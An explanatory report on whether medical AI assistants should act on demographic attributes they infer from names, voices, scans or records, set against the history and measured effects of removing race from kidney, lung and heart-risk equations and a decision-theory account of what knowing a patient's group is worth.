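# Should medical AI assistants use demographic attributes they infer about patients?

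## How a medical AI assistant comes to guess a patient's demographics

Medical AI assistants answer patients' health questions or support clinicians. They are built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Doctors have long adjusted their advice to a patient's age, sex and ethnicity. An assistant often has none of these facts, but it can guess them from a name, a way of writing, a voice, a scan or a stored record. The guess can change the assistant's advice, and people disagree about whether it should.

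For example, a patient might sign in as Linda Tran and ask whether to have a diabetes test. Tran is 30, feels well, exercises, and has normal blood pressure, no relatives with diabetes, and a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 24. Tran does not mention ethnicity, but the assistant has the name and a few turns of phrase that suggest English is not Tran's first language.

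The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) recommends that doctors consider testing adults without symptoms who have a BMI of 25 or more and at least one other risk factor, and start testing everyone else at 35. For people of Asian ancestry the BMI cut-off is 23, and Asian American ancestry itself counts as a risk factor. Whether Linda Tran should consider a test now or in five years therefore depends only on her ancestry. Her surname is Vietnamese, but she may have taken it by marriage.

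### Stated, recorded and inferred attributes

A demographic attribute is a group characteristic such as race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age or income level. If Tran types "I'm Vietnamese American", that is a stated attribute. If the assistant reads the same fact in a medical record or account profile, it is a recorded attribute. A recorded attribute can itself be a guess, since a receptionist may have filled in the field after a glance at the patient. An inferred attribute is one the assistant guesses from identity cues, whether or not it mentions the guess. Identity cues are features of the input, such as Tran's surname and phrasing, that correlate with an attribute without stating it.

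Experiments have found that a model can infer a patient's demographics without changing its advice, and can change its advice without making the inference. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight models that accept spoken questions. Most could tell a man's voice from a woman's. The researchers then asked the models to fit their answers to the speaker, including on health questions whose answers depend on sex. Most did this poorly from the voice alone, failing to use information they had, and did much better once a typed label gave the speaker's group.

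Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found a similar gap in text. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice, many containing a cue to the user's race or gender, and separately asked each model to guess the user's race. The health requests described symptoms and asked for a yes or no on seeing a doctor. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the same health answers whichever race it guessed, but it recommended starting salaries about $1,240 higher to users it guessed were Black than to users it guessed were White. The open model OLMo-2 never guessed that a user was Black from African American Vernacular English, yet that dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. A model's reply to a direct question about race is imperfect evidence of how the model works, as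 Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge, but the OLMo-2 result suggests that the form of a sentence can change a model's advice without the model first guessing the user's race.

Implicit personalization means that a model changes its answer because of an attribute it has inferred rather than been told. The dialect effect in OLMo-2 may not fit that definition, but that would not make patients any better off. Instructing the model to disregard race might also do little to stop the effect.

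### Where the guesses come from

An assistant can easily learn a user's name. According to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), ChatGPT's memory keeps a user's name for later chats, and the chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name. In the experiments by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for between 8.6% and 35.6% of users with names common among Black Americans, depending on the list of names. It did so for 9.7% of users when the cue was dialect, and for under 2% when the cue was earlier conversations by Black users. The content of a conversation can also be a cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, teenage slang or a question about playground games (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*).

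In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, a team led by Judy Gichoya of Emory University showed that standard image models can learn to predict a patient's race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports that models can also recover age and sex from scans. Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from these images and often have no record of it to hand, so they would not notice if an algorithm made worse decisions for one group. This is the main warning of *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System* (2021), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

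In Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables?* (2023), the biomedical data scientist James Zou describes a mechanism that doesn't depend on anatomy. Suppose patients of one race are mostly scanned on one type of machine because nearby hospitals own that type, while most of the scans showing lung disease in the training data came from another type. An algorithm that learns to associate the first type with health will miss disease in those patients, even though nobody gave it their race.

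A newer way for assistants to guess demographics is from a patient's voice. Ambilduke and colleagues found that models recognise gender from speech more easily than age, and do worst with elderly speakers. Speech can also change medical advice in other ways. In *MedVoiceBias* (2025), GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery in 26.5% of typed cases and 5.3% of spoken ones. Transcripts of the recordings also produced significant shifts in three of the six models, so speech recognition errors account for some of the difference, and the figures do not isolate the effect of sounding old or female.

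Connected records and saved memories give an assistant attributes that the patient may have forgotten sharing. Since July 2026, users in the United States have been able to connect hospital records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. At launch, ChatGPT asked permission before each use of this data by default. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, since a change in September, new connections follow the user's general setting for plugins. The default is "Allow low-risk actions", and users can choose "Always ask" instead. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from the connected data, but it can create them from conversations that use the data and use those memories in later chats.

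The remaining route is in the model's internal activity. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied two of Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, tools that break this activity into separate features. Only 4.3% of the US hospital discharge summaries they used mentioned race, yet one feature tracked whether the patient was Black. It responded to the words "African American", and also to cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds. When the researchers turned this feature up, the share of patients the models rated at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning up a feature linked to white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models never gave race as a reason in their written explanations. Because the researchers forced the feature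 well above its usual level, the experiment shows that the route exists but not how much it affects answers in ordinary use.

Yan and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use, though they asked for film recommendations instead of medical advice. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained identity cues, ended each with a request for five films, and compared the internal activity of five small models. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users changed none. For the cues associated with Black users and children, larger internal differences between paired conversations came with larger changes in the films. Removing the internal signal during generation often suppressed the effect better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased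 stereotyping. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) located patient gender in a narrow part of a model but found race spread over many layers, so race may be harder to remove than gender.

### Why medicine uses demographics at all

Doctors usually use a patient's demographic group as a proxy for something harder to observe, most often biology, exposure or access to care.

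The BMI cut-off is an example of a biological difference. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national screening recommendations, attributes the lower cut-off for Asian Americans to differences in body fat, which make the usual cut-offs understate their risk. Exposure covers polluted air, dangerous work, poor food, and years of smoking in the household. Access covers failures of the health system. A patient from a group that sees doctors less often is more likely to have an undiagnosed disease, even if the disease is no more common in that group.

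Using a demographic group as a stand-in for a patient's biology fails when the patient differs from the group. Doctors diagnose diabetes partly from A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, with a cut-off of 6.5%. About 11% of Black Americans carry a genetic variant that lowers the A1C reading without lowering glucose. In men with the variant, the reading is about 0.8 percentage points lower, so a man whose A1C should be 6.7% would test at 5.9% and be classified as at risk instead of diabetic. Adjusting every Black patient's result upwards would misclassify many of the other 89%, whereas a test for the variant would show whose readings are affected. The American Diabetes Association warns against using race or ancestry as a proxy for poorly understood genetic differences, but the same document lists both among the reasons to screen for diabetes.

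Age and sex are also stand-ins, but they are less controversial. Age comes from a date of birth, means the same in every country and closely tracks the risk of most chronic diseases. Sex usually determines whether a patient has a cervix or a prostate to examine, though surgery and gender transition can break that link, and then what matters is which organs the patient has. Both attributes can still invite stereotypes. For example, Ambilduke and colleagues declined to define a special style of answer for elderly speakers because it would require assumptions about their minds.

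Race is less clearly a measure of anything in the body. Zou calls it a social construct whose categories vary by country and century, and considers genetic ancestry more relevant to health care. The American label "Asian" puts people from Japan and India under a single BMI cut-off. Using race in clinical formulas has also done harm. The best-known example is the old kidney equation, which gave higher results for Black patients. But a patient like Tran can lose years of warning if the doctor doesn't consider ancestry.

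### Calibration, thresholds and net benefit

Three ideas from medical statistics help in judging such trade-offs. One is calibration, which means that predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a calculator gives 1,000 people a 10% risk of diabetes, about 100 of them should turn out to have it. A calculator can be calibrated for the population as a whole but not for a group within it, as with a BMI rule that understates risk for Asian Americans.

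A decision threshold is the risk level above which testing or treatment should do more good than harm. It depends on the harms and expense of acting and of not acting, so a cheap blood test has a low threshold and major surgery a high one. A demographic attribute affects the decision only if it moves the patient's estimated risk across the threshold. At 36, Tran should have the test regardless of ancestry, and so should a 30-year-old with a BMI of 27 and high blood pressure.

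Net benefit measures the gain from correct interventions and the harm from needless ones on one scale. The threshold sets their relative weights. Someone who would accept a test at a 10% risk is accepting nine needless tests for one detected case, so each needless test counts as one-ninth of a detected case. Suppose one rule tests 100 people in every 1,000 and finds 30 cases. Its net benefit is 30 minus 70/9, or about 22. Another rule tests 200 and finds 36 cases, so its net benefit is 36 minus 164/9, or about 18. The second rule is worse at that threshold even though it detects more disease.

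### The assistant's four choices

When an attribute might matter and the patient has not stated it, an assistant can do one of four things.

- Ignore the attribute. Tran hears that testing usually starts at 35.
- Ask for it. The assistant explains that the BMI cut-off is lower for people of Asian ancestry and asks whether that applies.
- Use the guess and say so. The assistant recommends a test now, adds that it has assumed Asian ancestry from the name, and invites a correction.
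- Use the guess silently. Tran gets the recommendation without the reason.

The simple case for ignoring name-based guesses, made by Eloundou and colleagues, is that nobody can reliably infer demographic attributes from names. But an assistant that ignores ethnicity still has to apply some screening rule, and the general rule is the one for people who are not Asian. When a request held no demographic cue, two of the three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested guessed that nearly every user was White, while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown". A different rule, such as screening everyone from a set age, can reduce the problem because it requires no knowledge of ethnicity. Pharmacy Times reported on researchers who found that the Task Force's 2021 screening criteria were most likely to miss Asian Americans and examined other age and BMI cut-offs.

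Asking takes the patient a moment and can cause discomfort, but it gives the assistant a stated attribute instead of a guess. OpenAI lists asking for missing context among the skills it trains for health conversations. An assistant can also give both cut-offs and let Tran apply the right one, so nobody has to disclose anything.

OpenAI already openly uses one inferred attribute, age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as conversation topics and times of use. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave. Users moved to the teenage version receive an email and a prompt, and adults can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage protections, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). These safeguards are harder to apply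 to ethnicity, because no document proves ancestry to a chatbot and often no default is clearly the safe one.

Telling people what a chatbot has guessed about them at least lets them catch mistakes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents a screen that shows users the chatbot's guesses about their age, gender and education, and one version lets users change them. In the trial, the guesses improved over the conversation for men but barely improved for women, whose gender and education the system often got wrong.

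The argument for acting on a guess, which Eloundou and colleagues also set out, is that it may serve the user better on average. If the assistant does so silently, a correct guess gets Tran an earlier test with no awkward question. A wrong guess is very hard to catch because, as Yan and colleagues point out, users cannot see the signal, contest it or opt out. The effect of acting on guesses on people over time is largely unstudied. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed users of personalised chatbots but told its models not to speculate about participants, and it identifies adjustment to inferred traits as an important gap for future research.

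## What happened when race was removed from clinical equations

Doctors have already tried ignoring a demographic attribute on a large scale. Since 2020, US medical societies have replaced standard race-corrected equations, whose results depend on the patient's race, with race-free ones. The new equations estimate kidney function, lung function, heart disease risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Many patients now get a different number from the same blood or breathing test, and researchers have begun to measure how that affects their care.

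### How race entered the equations

Race usually entered clinical equations when researchers ran a regression on patient data to see which characteristics predicted the outcome, and kept the ones that did.

Kidney function is one example. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute, is cumbersome to measure directly. Laboratories therefore estimate it (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the first widely used equation to 1999. Its developers justified a race term by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average, and the equation raised every Black patient's result by 21%. Its 2009 successor, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) equation,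 cut the increase to 16%.

According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, the first person to report lung measurements by race was Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation physician who claimed a 20% "deficiency" in Black people. The modern race correction for lung tests dates from 1974, when two researchers compared Black and white asbestos workers and proposed a fixed factor of 1.132 between the two groups' normal values. They conceded that social or economic factors might have contributed, but thought the gap was too consistent for these to matter much (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025, *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*). In 1978 the US workplace safety regulator required race correction in lung tests for cotton workers, to stop employers from turning away healthy Black applicants.

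### The paper and the campaigns that turned opinion

Medical students led the early campaign against race correction, and the campaign gained momentum after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?* describes petitions at leading medical schools, many of which set up task forces and then dropped the race correction for kidney function. Chi-yuan Hsu, chief of nephrology at the University of California, San Francisco, told the magazine that he also wanted race out of the equation but that removing it was complicated.

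In June 2020 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, which lists 13 race-corrected tools from eight specialties. Vyas and colleagues accept that the tools' developers followed "a defensible empirical logic", but think they were wrong to turn a correlation into a correction without asking what race stood for. People vary genetically more within racial groups than between them, and the gaps in the data more likely reflect the effects of racism, such as chronic stress, than a genetic difference that might justify a correction. In that case, a correction treats the damage as normal for the group and can steer care away from people who need it.

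An American Heart Association score for heart failure added three points for patients who were not Black, so Black patients looked less likely to die and less in need of specialist care. The calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of success, which could steer them towards another caesarean. The racial categories were also crude, and guidelines gave doctors no instructions for the eGFR of a patient with a white mother and a Black father.

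Vyas and colleagues object to race corrections whether they raise or lower a patient's estimated risk. A surgical risk calculator put a low-risk white patient's chance of dying in a bypass operation at 0.492% and an otherwise identical Black patient's at 0.586%, and they feared that the higher figure would steer Black patients away from surgery. Whether a higher number helps a patient depends on what the doctor does with it. For most of the tools, they give reasons to expect harm but no measurements of it. They ask doctors to check whether a correction rests on robust evidence, whether a plausible causal mechanism supports it, and whether it would relieve or worsen inequities.

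Race remains in most of the calculators that have used it. *Online database of clinical algorithms with race and ethnicity* (Visweswaran, Sadhu and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 such calculators, 42 of which predict risk. Developers had revised seven to drop race, leaving 41 that still used it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi's May 2026 count of "at least 42" comes from the same database and includes some of the revised tools. The database also lists 15 medicines whose US labels contain guidance based on race or ethnicity. ENGAGE, a $2.6 million programme whose partners include the calculator website MDCalc, is now choosing which equations to redesign next.

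### The kidney equation, worked through

The 2009 CKD-EPI equation is:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. When creatinine is above κ, as it is in anyone with failing kidneys, the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect. The result is in millilitres per minute, scaled to a body surface of 1.73 square metres. An eGFR that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease.

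The 2021 race-free equation is:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

In the new equation, α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. Its developers deleted the race factor of 1.159 and refitted the other terms to Black and non-Black participants together, which produces a single curve between the two old ones. A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology spent ten months comparing the options and told all US laboratories to adopt it, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

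For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.58, the choice of equation gives these results:

| Equation | If he is Black | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race factor | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| 2009, factor deleted | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2021, refitted | 19.2 | 19.2 |

In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a donated kidney once their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney. Under the 2009 equation, a man with an unadjusted eGFR of 18 could start his wait if he was white but not if he was Black, because the equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, which gave 20.9. A Black patient's unadjusted value had to fall to 17.3 before the laboratory reported 20, which would take about 16 months longer for someone losing two points a year.

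The refit also changes other patients' results. A white man of the same age sees his result rise from 19.0 to 20.2, so he has to wait longer to qualify.

### Who would be reclassified

The first studies of removing race took stored test results, ran them through a formula with no race term and counted how many people crossed a threshold. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021, *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*) studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. They found that patients reached an eGFR below 20 sooner when it was calculated without the race factor, and that neither version of the formula agreed well with directly measured kidney function.

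The most quoted national figures come from a 2021 estimate cited in NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025). According to that estimate, removing the race adjustment from the older equations could give 3.3 million more Black Americans a diagnosis of stage 3 kidney disease, qualify 300,000 more for a specialist referral and make 31,000 more eligible for transplant evaluation. The refitted equation changes Black patients' results less, so it should add fewer diagnoses among them, and it removes some diagnoses among other patients.

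Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reclassified one in three of its Black patients after race was removed from the calculation, according to a count from its own records in *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*. Reclassification helps a patient only if someone acts on it.

### What happened to kidney care afterwards

Stanford Health Care adopted the race-free equation on December 1, 2021. In *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024) used the records of more than 547,000 adults who had a creatinine test between January 2019 and September 2023 to compare rates of referrals and visits to kidney specialists before and after the switch. Neither rate changed, for Black patients or for patients overall.

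In Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, Cusick explains that eGFR alone does not guide doctors' decisions. The team points to income, insurance and access to care as the likelier causes of unequal outcomes. The study's finding could also reflect dilution, because most people who have a creatinine test are nowhere near a referral threshold. Visweswaran and colleagues note that a new algorithm changes everybody's result but the clinical decision for only a small subset. The study covers one health system and less than two years after the switch, so it cannot exclude a small or slow effect.

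Removing race had a measurable effect on the transplant waiting list, which has a hard eGFR threshold of 20. The national transplant network banned race-based eGFR for listing in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required every transplant centre to look for Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and to backdate their waiting time. According to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses US transplant data, the evidence must show that a patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it.

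HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) summarises a national study of 181,314 transplant candidates. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 of them received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures the jump when a policy starts. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the change among all other candidates was 0.6 per 1,000 and not statistically significant. Rates in both groups then drifted down at the same pace. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, since a general rise in the supply of kidneys would have helped everyone.

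The remedy missed many people. Obayemi and colleagues found that, of 274 Black patients at a large Chicago transplant centre whom the network had identified as candidates for extra time, 109 received it. The centre could find no qualifying laboratory result for another 104, and 35 had died or left the list. The 109 gained 2.7 years on average, and one gained 21. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received an adjustment in the first year, with wide variation between centres, according to *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026). Jesse Schold, who led that research, suggests that patients with better access to care probably also had more old test results.

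The Chicago centre found these patients using a list of people who had identified as Black when they joined the queue. Repairing the harm done by a race term therefore depended on a record of race, so a system that had deleted that record could not have done it.

Drug dosing has been slower to change. Pharmacists have long set doses with the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which is nearly 50 years old. It has no race term, but it was developed with data from white men. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation and a group of US pharmacy organisations called for a switch to the 2021 equation, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *A Race-Free eGFR Formula Could Improve Care for Patients With Kidney Disease*. An equation without a race term can still fit one group better than others if its data came only from that group.

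### Lungs: diagnoses, jobs and disability pay

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out. One of its main results is FEV1, the volume exhaled in the first second. Tall people blow out more than short people, so doctors use a reference equation to calculate the volume expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. They express the patient's result as a percentage of that volume or as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below it. By convention, a result below the 5th percentile for healthy people counts as abnormal.

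In 2012 an international group, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), published equations with separate expected lung function values for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, plus an average for everyone else. Its 2022 replacement, GLI-Global, weights the four groups equally and gives the same expected values regardless of race. The American Thoracic Society has recommended GLI-Global for every patient since 2023.

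Suppose the 2012 equations predict that a white man will blow 3.5 litres and a Black man of the same age and height 3.0, while the new equation predicts 3.31 for both. A Black man who blows 2.6 litres falls from 87% of his predicted value to 79%. A white man who blows 2.7 litres rises from 77% to 82%. If anyone below 80% is diagnosed, the Black man gains a diagnosis and the white man loses his.

GLI-Global has no race term, but using it still implies a view about why the groups differ. Adibi and Sadatsafavi worked out that view with a simple ratio:

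implied share = (GLI-Global value − group's 2012 value) ÷ (white 2012 value − group's 2012 value)

Two researchers used US survey data on 9,878 adults to estimate what share of the racial gaps in lung function GLI-Global implicitly attributes to pollution, poverty and other exposures, rather than to harmless differences. The share was 62% for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults. An earlier analysis by a team that included both researchers attributed 26% and 7% of the gaps to social causes. If that analysis is right, GLI-Global labels some healthy Black people as impaired. But the earlier analysis covered only the exposures that the survey recorded, so the true shares may be higher.

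In the most detailed national projection, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, James Diao and colleagues estimated that removing race from lung-function equations would change whether or how doctors classify a breathing impairment for about 12.5 million Americans. Classifications of non-obstructive impairment would more than double among Black people and fall by about two-thirds among white people. Eligibility for certain jobs would change for about 2.3 million people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

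Removing race from lung function equations raises the expected values for Black people. This can help Black patients get a diagnosis, but it can also keep Black applicants out of jobs such as firefighting and commercial driving, which may require a given level of lung function relative to the expected value. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that race-specific equations preserved equal opportunity in hiring but risked missed diagnoses.

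Compensation works the other way, because a worker whose lungs look healthier gets less money. In a Baltimore lawsuit in the 1990s, the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment and so could not join a class action. The judge rejected the argument in 1999. Most US states still base compensation on a guide from the American Medical Association whose latest edition recommends race-based lung equations. The guide's editors accepted a race-neutral revision in July 2024 but had not published it a year later. Federal rules for some workplace and veterans' programmes also still required race-based equations in July 2025. Khazanchi and colleagues acknowledge that some workers will lose pay under the new equations and suggest phasing in the change. They also say spirometry poorly predicts whether someone can do a job, whichever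 equation a doctor uses.

Evidence that the new equation is more accurate is weaker than it looks. Diao's team found that the old and new equations predicted 11 clinical outcomes about equally well. Khazanchi and colleagues cite other work in which race-neutral equations predicted symptoms and hospital stays better. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this kind of comparison with an obviously wrong equation that expected the same FEV1 from everyone regardless of age, height or sex. They measured the chance that a person who died within ten years had a worse score than a person who survived. This was 0.604 for the race-specific equations, 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.787 for the wrong equation. The wrong equation probably did well because old people have low lung volumes and die sooner, so predicting death well does not make an equation a good standard of healthy lungs.

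They also argue that a doctor choosing treatment needs the same lung function score to mean the same risk for Black and white patients, whereas an employer screening applicants may need equal pass rates. Several studies found that Black and white people with the same raw lung volume have about the same risk of death. Without race correction, the same score therefore means about the same risk for both groups, but Black people score lower on average. A race-specific score removes the average difference, but then the same score means a higher risk for a Black patient. No single score can meet both needs while average lung volumes differ between groups.

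### Heart disease: the pooled cohort equations and PREVENT

From 2013, US guidelines recommended that doctors estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke with the pooled cohort equations, which use race as an input. Researchers built the equations from studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990. *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, an opinion piece in Undark by the physician LaShyra Nolen, describes the prompt in the equations' calculator: "Black, White, or other?" Nolen often had to guess or ask, because race was hard to find in the record.

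Researchers at Boston University found that the old equations gave Black and white patients sharply different risk estimates, a gap they called biologically implausible. They proposed replacing race with the causes it stands in for, such as access to care, education and economic position, according to *Clinical algorithms should use social factors instead of race, study says* in Becker's Hospital Review.

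The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations have no race term. The association developed them with data from about 6 million people. They cover ages 30 to 79 instead of 40 to 75, and add kidney function as a predictor and heart failure as an outcome. PREVENT can estimate risk over 30 years as well as 10, and can use the patient's zip code as a measure of local deprivation, which, like race, is a group-level stand-in for the patient's own circumstances. In March 2026 the association and the American College of Cardiology replaced the pooled cohort equations with PREVENT in their guidelines.

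The new equations produce much lower risk estimates for most people. In a 2024 projection in *JAMA*, Diao and colleagues estimated that 14.3 million fewer US adults would be taking or eligible for cholesterol-lowering statins if doctors kept the old treatment threshold. The change would affect a larger share of Black adults than of white adults. Over ten years, the lost treatment could lead to about 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes. A guideline committee can offset much of this by recommending statins at a lower estimated risk, so the projection shows the effect of changing the equations alone, not the effect of the 2026 guideline.

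Little of the projected drop can be attributed to removing race. PREVENT also replaced decades-old data, and heart disease death rates have fallen since the 1960s. Comparing PREVENT with the pooled cohort equations shows the effect of the whole redesign, and only deleting race from the older equations would give a different result.

### The case that removal does harm

Critics of removal argue that if outcomes differ between groups, an equation that omits race will be miscalibrated for at least one of them. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the concern that this lowers accuracy for everyone and harms minority patients most. For this reason, two medical societies kept race in their calculators for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures. In the US version of the fracture calculator, a Black woman's estimated risk is 0.43 times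 that of a white woman with the same other risk factors. Averaging the two groups would lead some Black women to take drugs they do not need and falsely reassure some white women.

As predicted, the 2021 kidney equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others, according to the review *Cystatin C*. When kidney function is low, doctors reduce or avoid drugs that the kidneys clear, so an underestimate can deprive a patient of treatment. For example, the US label for metformin, a common first drug for type 2 diabetes, rules it out below an eGFR of 30. A 55-year-old Black man whose eGFR was 32 under the 2009 equation would be at about 29 under the 2021 one, and would lose the drug even if his true kidney function were above 30.

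Vyas and colleagues knew of this objection in 2020 and replied that as long as the cause of higher creatinine remained uncertain, doctors should prefer the error that might reduce inequities. That choice depends on which mistake is worse, and the answer can differ between a transplant referral and a drug dose. Calculations of net benefit can make the comparison explicit.

The race factor may also have been less accurate than its defenders assumed. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a 2026 study in England, compared equations with directly measured GFR in adults with moderate kidney disease. The 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black participants than in white ones, as critics say, but removing the race factor from the 2009 equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy in Black participants. A factor derived from American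 data may not transfer to other countries. *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required* found the adjustment unnecessary in a study of 100 Brazilians, 61 of them African Brazilian. The European laboratory federation supports using the 2009 equation without the factor for Black patients.

A better response is to measure something closer to kidney function. Cystatin C, a blood protein, depends less on muscle than creatinine does, so using it removes the original reason for the race correction. The English study found no evidence of a racial difference in accuracy for any equation that used it. The 2024 meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* found that equations combining creatinine and cystatin C had the same average error, 1.8 units, in Black and non-Black participants, though the estimate for Black participants was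 much less certain (range −6.1 to 2.6). A 2026 review, *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, also reports that the race-free equation with both markers was more accurate and left smaller racial differences.

The cystatin C test, like the genetic test for misleading A1C readings, replaces a guess based on the patient's group with information about the individual. Where no such test exists, as with surgical risk, developers who remove race must either accept a less accurate equation or use other proxies. For example, the revised calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean dropped race and ethnicity and added a history of chronic high blood pressure.

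### What each kind of study can show

Reclassification studies apply the old and new equations to stored measurements, so they can cover a whole country quickly. They count the people who fall on different sides of a threshold depending on the equation. Predicting changes in care from these counts requires assuming that doctors follow the threshold, and at Stanford the change in equation did not alter referrals. The predictions are more credible for rules that leave little discretion, such as the eGFR limit for transplants or a disability rating.

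Accuracy studies need a true value to compare with the estimate. Kidney researchers can get one by measuring filtration directly in a few hundred or a few thousand volunteers. Lung researchers cannot, because nobody can measure how much air a sick person would exhale if healthy. Instead, they test how well an equation predicts symptoms and deaths, which has the problem that the absurd equation exposed. Heart disease researchers can wait and count heart attacks, but preventive treatment changes the outcome they are trying to predict.

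Before-and-after studies track what doctors did, but other things change in the same months. The Stanford data cover the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted routine appointments. The transplant study is less affected by this problem because it uses candidates of other races as a comparison group. However, it measured the effect of restoring lost waiting time, and does not show how many more transplants Black patients will receive in future because laboratories use a different equation.

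All of these studies also rely on recorded race. They compare using it with leaving it out, and they cannot show what happens when a system leaves race out of the formula but infers it from the patient's other data.

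## What knowing a patient's group is worth in a decision

Dropping race from an equation matters to a patient only if it changes a decision, and we can use decision theory to calculate the value of that change. Several economists have used it to argue that doctors should take race into account whenever it helps to predict disease. The same calculations show that the benefit of doing so is usually small. They can also be used to work out the value of asking a patient about ancestry when an assistant has only guessed it.

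### Why ignoring a useful attribute should make care worse

The economist Manski (2022) concluded in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* that leaving race out "would harm patients of all races". In his argument, a doctor knows some facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure, and does best by giving each group of patients who share those facts the treatment that helps the group most on average. Adding race splits some groups into smaller ones. If the same treatment is still best for all the smaller groups, nobody gains or loses. If a different treatment is better for one of them, its members gain on average. Using race therefore cannot make the average result worse.

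Putting a number on the gain requires a scale. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, count the benefit of intervening for someone who has the disease as 1. They charge everyone who gets the test or treatment a cost c, which covers money, time and side effects. A person with risk r then gains r − c on average. At the decision threshold t the average gain is zero, so c must equal t, and the gain is r − t. (Net benefit, as defined earlier, is this quantity divided by 1 − t, which makes almost no difference at thresholds of 1% or 2%.)

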